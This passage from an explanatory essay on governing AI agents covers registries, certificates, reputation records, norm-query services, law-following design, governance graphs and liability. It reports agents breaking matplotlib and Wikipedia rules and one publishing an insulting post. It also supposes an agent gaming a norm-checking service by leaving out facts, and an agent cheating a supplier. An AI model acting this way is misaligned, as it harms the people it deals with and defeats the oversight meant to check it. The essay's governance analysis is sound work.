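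Registration would have made little difference to matplotlib or Wikipedia unless the websites had required it. Many of their contributors use pseudonyms, and Wikipedia strictly enforces a rule against revealing an editor's real identity. To keep out unregistered agents, a site would have to make everyone except registered agents prove they were human. A registry could reduce the loss of privacy by keeping operators' names confidential unless a court asked for them, but honest people would still have to go through the checks.

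It is also hard to decide what to register. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, and the personality file included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, so an entry describing the model or the instructions would soon have been out of date. The operator's name would have stayed correct, so it is probably the most useful thing to record.

An off-switch can also do a lot of damage if somebody uses it by mistake. A supermarket whose purchasing agent lost its registration on a Friday could have empty shelves by Monday. A workable system would need a fast appeals process and a way for human buyers to take over.

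Little of this exists in law. Hadfield found no registration regime specifically for AI in the United States. Companies that make AI register there as ordinary businesses, while products such as medical devices follow their own registration rules. China registers algorithms and chatbots. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act imposes record-keeping, disclosure and transparency duties on certain AI providers. These rules cover companies, models and products, so they don't give a supplier a public register for looking up an agent that places an order. Private companies are exploring their own registers, but Hadfield points out that a private scheme can govern only its members and the parties to a transaction.

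### Certificates and reputation records

With registration, a supplier can find out whom to sue, but not whether the agent is likely to behave well. Hadfield and her co-authors suggest adapting two existing tools for this. One is the certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites so that a browser can distinguish a bank's real site from a copy. Such an authority could also certify that an agent has had particular training or meets a standard of conduct, and withdraw the certificate if the agent falls short.

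Today's certificate authorities cannot test an agent's behaviour, and an agent can change after it passes a test. MJ Rathbun's conduct probably depended heavily on a page of plain-English instructions that its operator could edit at any time. Matplotlib's maintainers would have learned very little from a certificate for the underlying model. The certifier would have to test the model together with its instructions and tools, and confirm at each transaction that the same combination was running.

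The other tool is a reputation record like the ratings on shopping sites. An agent has more to lose by breaking a contract if future trading partners can see that it did. But Hadfield and Koh warn that keeping full records forever isn't always best. Buyers may concentrate on the few agents with long, favourable records and never try a good new one. An agent might also lose all its business over one accident. And if agents can erase or falsify their records, then in one model they cite, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players, although players with medium-length lives can sometimes sustain it.

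Unlike people, AI agents can be copied, so institutions must decide whether the copies share a reputation. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of one purchasing agent, and one of them charges a supplier for stock that the supermarket itself lost. If each copy has a separate record, the other 999 records stay clean, although those copies may well do the same in the same situation. A shared record would warn their suppliers, but it would also count against every copy for what might have been one user's bad instructions. The record should therefore show both the model and the user.

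### Asking before acting

Agents could also avoid many violations if they could find out in advance whether an action was allowed. Online platforms already check uploads against shared databases of digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. This works because a file either matches a fingerprint or doesn't. A duty to deal "fairly" with suppliers can't be checked this way, so somebody has to judge whether an action meets it.

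Hadfield and her co-authors propose new bodies called Model Specification Institutions. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a public document setting out what agents may do in a given area. The institution would then produce examples of good and bad conduct for training agents, and run an online service that agents could query while they work. A democratic procedure, rather than the developers, would determine who the members are, much as the law governs how courts select jurors. A trade association could set up such an institution for members who wanted to join, and a government could run one for rules that everyone must obey.

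Suppose a local official sends the supermarket's purchasing agent a message urging it to stop buying from a particular dairy. The retailers' association runs a service of this kind, and its document forbids members' agents to choose suppliers in response to political pressure. The agent sends the service a description of the message and of its own dealings with the dairy.

If the official's complaint is that the dairy opposed his re-election, the rule is clear and the agent keeps buying. If he alleges that the dairy mistreats its workers, the answer is less obvious, because a retailer might have good reasons to avoid such a supplier no matter who complains. The service first checks a government database for a court ruling against the dairy. It finds none, so it looks at how past juries decided similar cases and predicts how a new jury would decide this one.

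Whether to trust the prediction depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a human jury costs £500 and a wrong decision about the dairy costs £10,000. Asking the jury is worthwhile if the prediction has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the service is 97% sure that a jury would tell the agent to keep buying, the expected cost of a mistake is £300, so the agent can rely on the prediction. If the service is 60% sure, the expected cost is £4,000, and the case should go to real people. Until they decide, the agent continues to buy from the dairy. The service then adds their decision to the examples it uses for later predictions.

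Such a service would take over much of the work of learning norms, which is much harder for language models than following a norm they have been told. But Hadfield and her co-authors propose the institutions as a research agenda and report no trials, so it isn't clear how well they would work.

An agent could easily game the service, because the answer depends on a description the agent writes. An agent trying to drop the dairy could leave out the official's message and mention only the workers. Lawyers face the same problem with clients who don't tell them everything. A log of the information the agent had when it asked would at least let an auditor find the omission afterwards.

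Companies could also shop around for the most lenient institution. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a scheme called regulatory markets that suggests a safeguard. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private regulators to work out the detailed requirements. Companies choose their regulator, but each regulator must keep showing the government that its methods achieve the outcomes. Hadfield and Clark designed the scheme for AI developers, but similar licensing could restrain lenient specification institutions.

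### Building obedience to the law into the agent

A service like this helps only if the agent consults it and accepts the answer. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose building obedience to the law into the agent itself. Developers would design agents, especially those in high-stakes positions such as government, to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them.

Hadfield and her co-authors consider designing agents to follow the law worth pursuing but insufficient, because the law always leaves gaps. One reply is that the approach can be useful without covering every case. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, where many cases are clear. For example, an agent can recognize without a jury that it may not file a false report about a competitor. Language models can also read statutes and judgments in ordinary language,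 so nobody has to translate the whole law into code first. The approach seems right for the worst violations, and an agent designed to refuse them will do so even when nobody could trace its operator. In unclear cases, a law-following agent could consult a specification institution, so the two proposals fit together fairly well.

Most of the rules a newcomer has to learn are not laws, so building agents to obey the law is not enough. When MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist submitted their work, they broke the rules of a software project and an encyclopedia, respectively. Built-in obedience is also less dependable when users can modify the model. Shambaugh points out that agents like MJ Rathbun run on a mixture of commercial and open models on people's own computers, where no company can shut them down.

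### Putting the rules outside the agent

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, would rely on neither the agent's training nor its goodwill. Their governance graph, which reduced collusion between simulated firms in the companion paper by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, is a general design for enforcing rules from outside. Formally, the graph of an agent's possible standings, such as active or fined, is

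$$G = (Q, E, \delta), \qquad \delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$$

where *Q* is the set of standings, *E* the permitted moves between them and Σ the signals that an observer can see. The function δ takes an agent's present standing and a signal, and gives its next standing. For example, an active agent that pays an invoice late moves to "warned", while a warned agent that pays late moves to "fined".

A document called the manifest states the rules in a fixed form. Each rule specifies who must obey it, what action it requires or forbids, when it applies and what happens if an agent breaks it. One for the grocery trade might read: "A purchasing agent must pay an undisputed invoice within 30 days of delivery, or else lose the right to place new orders for a week." A component called the Oracle compares public records of agents' behaviour with the manifest, and another called the Controller applies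 the penalty for any violation.

A prompt could contain the same sentence, but nothing outside the model would enforce its last part, so compliance would depend on how the model weighed the sentence against its other goals. Under the graph, an agent that ignores the sentence still loses the right to place orders. Auditors can also inspect the manifest and the penalty log without access to the model.

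The designer has to choose how many standings to include.

| Standings | Settings to choose | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Active, suspended | About 3 | A minor slip and a serious fraud bring the same suspension |
| Active, warned, suspended | About 9 | No financial penalty between a warning and suspension |
| Active, warned, fined, suspended | 18 or more | Harder to set correctly and harder for agents to understand |

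Wikipedia's treatment of TomWikiAssist followed a simple version of this pattern. Editors moved the account from active to blocked, then blocked it from its own talk page as well. They did the work of the Oracle and the Controller by hand, which is manageable with one talkative agent but would not be with thousands.

The theoretical case for the graph is that a large enough penalty makes compliance the best choice whatever an agent wants, assuming the Oracle catches every violation. A penalty deters much less when agents often escape it, so the design works best for conduct that leaves a clear public trace, such as a late payment.

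Pierucci and colleagues also argue that it is easier to check an institution than to check agents. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together, while the graph needs checking only once and the institution then tracks 1,000 standings. This does save work, but less than those figures suggest, because somebody would have to keep checking the graph as its population of agents changed. Whether a penalty is large enough depends on what agents can gain, and a new group may find a profitable scheme that the designers never considered.

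The graph also needs control over something agents want. A marketplace can suspend an agent's right to trade, and a software project can reject its code. Neither can stop the agent from publishing an insulting post on another website, so the victim has to seek redress from the person or company behind the agent.

### Who answers for a violation?

Several parties may contribute to the harm an agent does, including the model's developers, the company that turned the model into an agent and the user. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem" and looks for guidance in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

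That law can't be applied to AI agents unchanged, because it tends to hold an employer or client responsible according to how much control they had, so an operator might escape liability by exercising none. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond without asking, would benefit from this loophole. Kolt suggests looking instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Under the first test, the operator bears much of the responsibility, because they had access to the personality file and could have switched the agent off. The model companies could more easily pay compensation, but the operator had divided the work among them so that none saw everything the agent did.

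American agency law also makes clients liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. A comparable rule for AI would cover an operator who let an agent run for days without reading what it published. But the traditional rule applies only to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software that is so hard to predict. Victims of the strangest failures may have no remedy if courts keep the limit, but small firms may be afraid to use agents at all if courts drop it. Requiring users to insure their agents might be a reasonable compromise, since insurers could charge more for agents that run unsupervised.

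The standard of care creates another dilemma. Human agents with special skills must meet a higher standard, which suggests that an agent built to buy groceries should be held responsible for mistakes that the law would excuse in a general assistant. Kolt warns that large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies that would make them less safe. Holding every agent that performs a task to the same standard would remove that incentive.

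Applying any of these rules requires proof of what the agent did. Kolt discusses proposals for real-time monitoring, logs of agents' actions, and identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved. In a town simulated by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, a signed record of every action proved far more of the reported crimes than witnesses could. Real logs would need similar protection against tampering and would contain much confidential business information.

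Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually become legal persons, as companies are, so that people can sue them directly. A supplier would then not have to trace the user behind every order. But a legal person can pay only from what it owns. Suppose an agent has £10,000 in its account and earns its owner £20,000 by cheating a supplier out of £100,000. If the owner has already withdrawn the profit and the court can take only what is in the agent's account, the owner still gains £10,000. Hadfield accepts that agents would need enough assets or insurance to meet claims against them, and the law might also have to let victims pursue an owner who deliberately left an agent underfunded.
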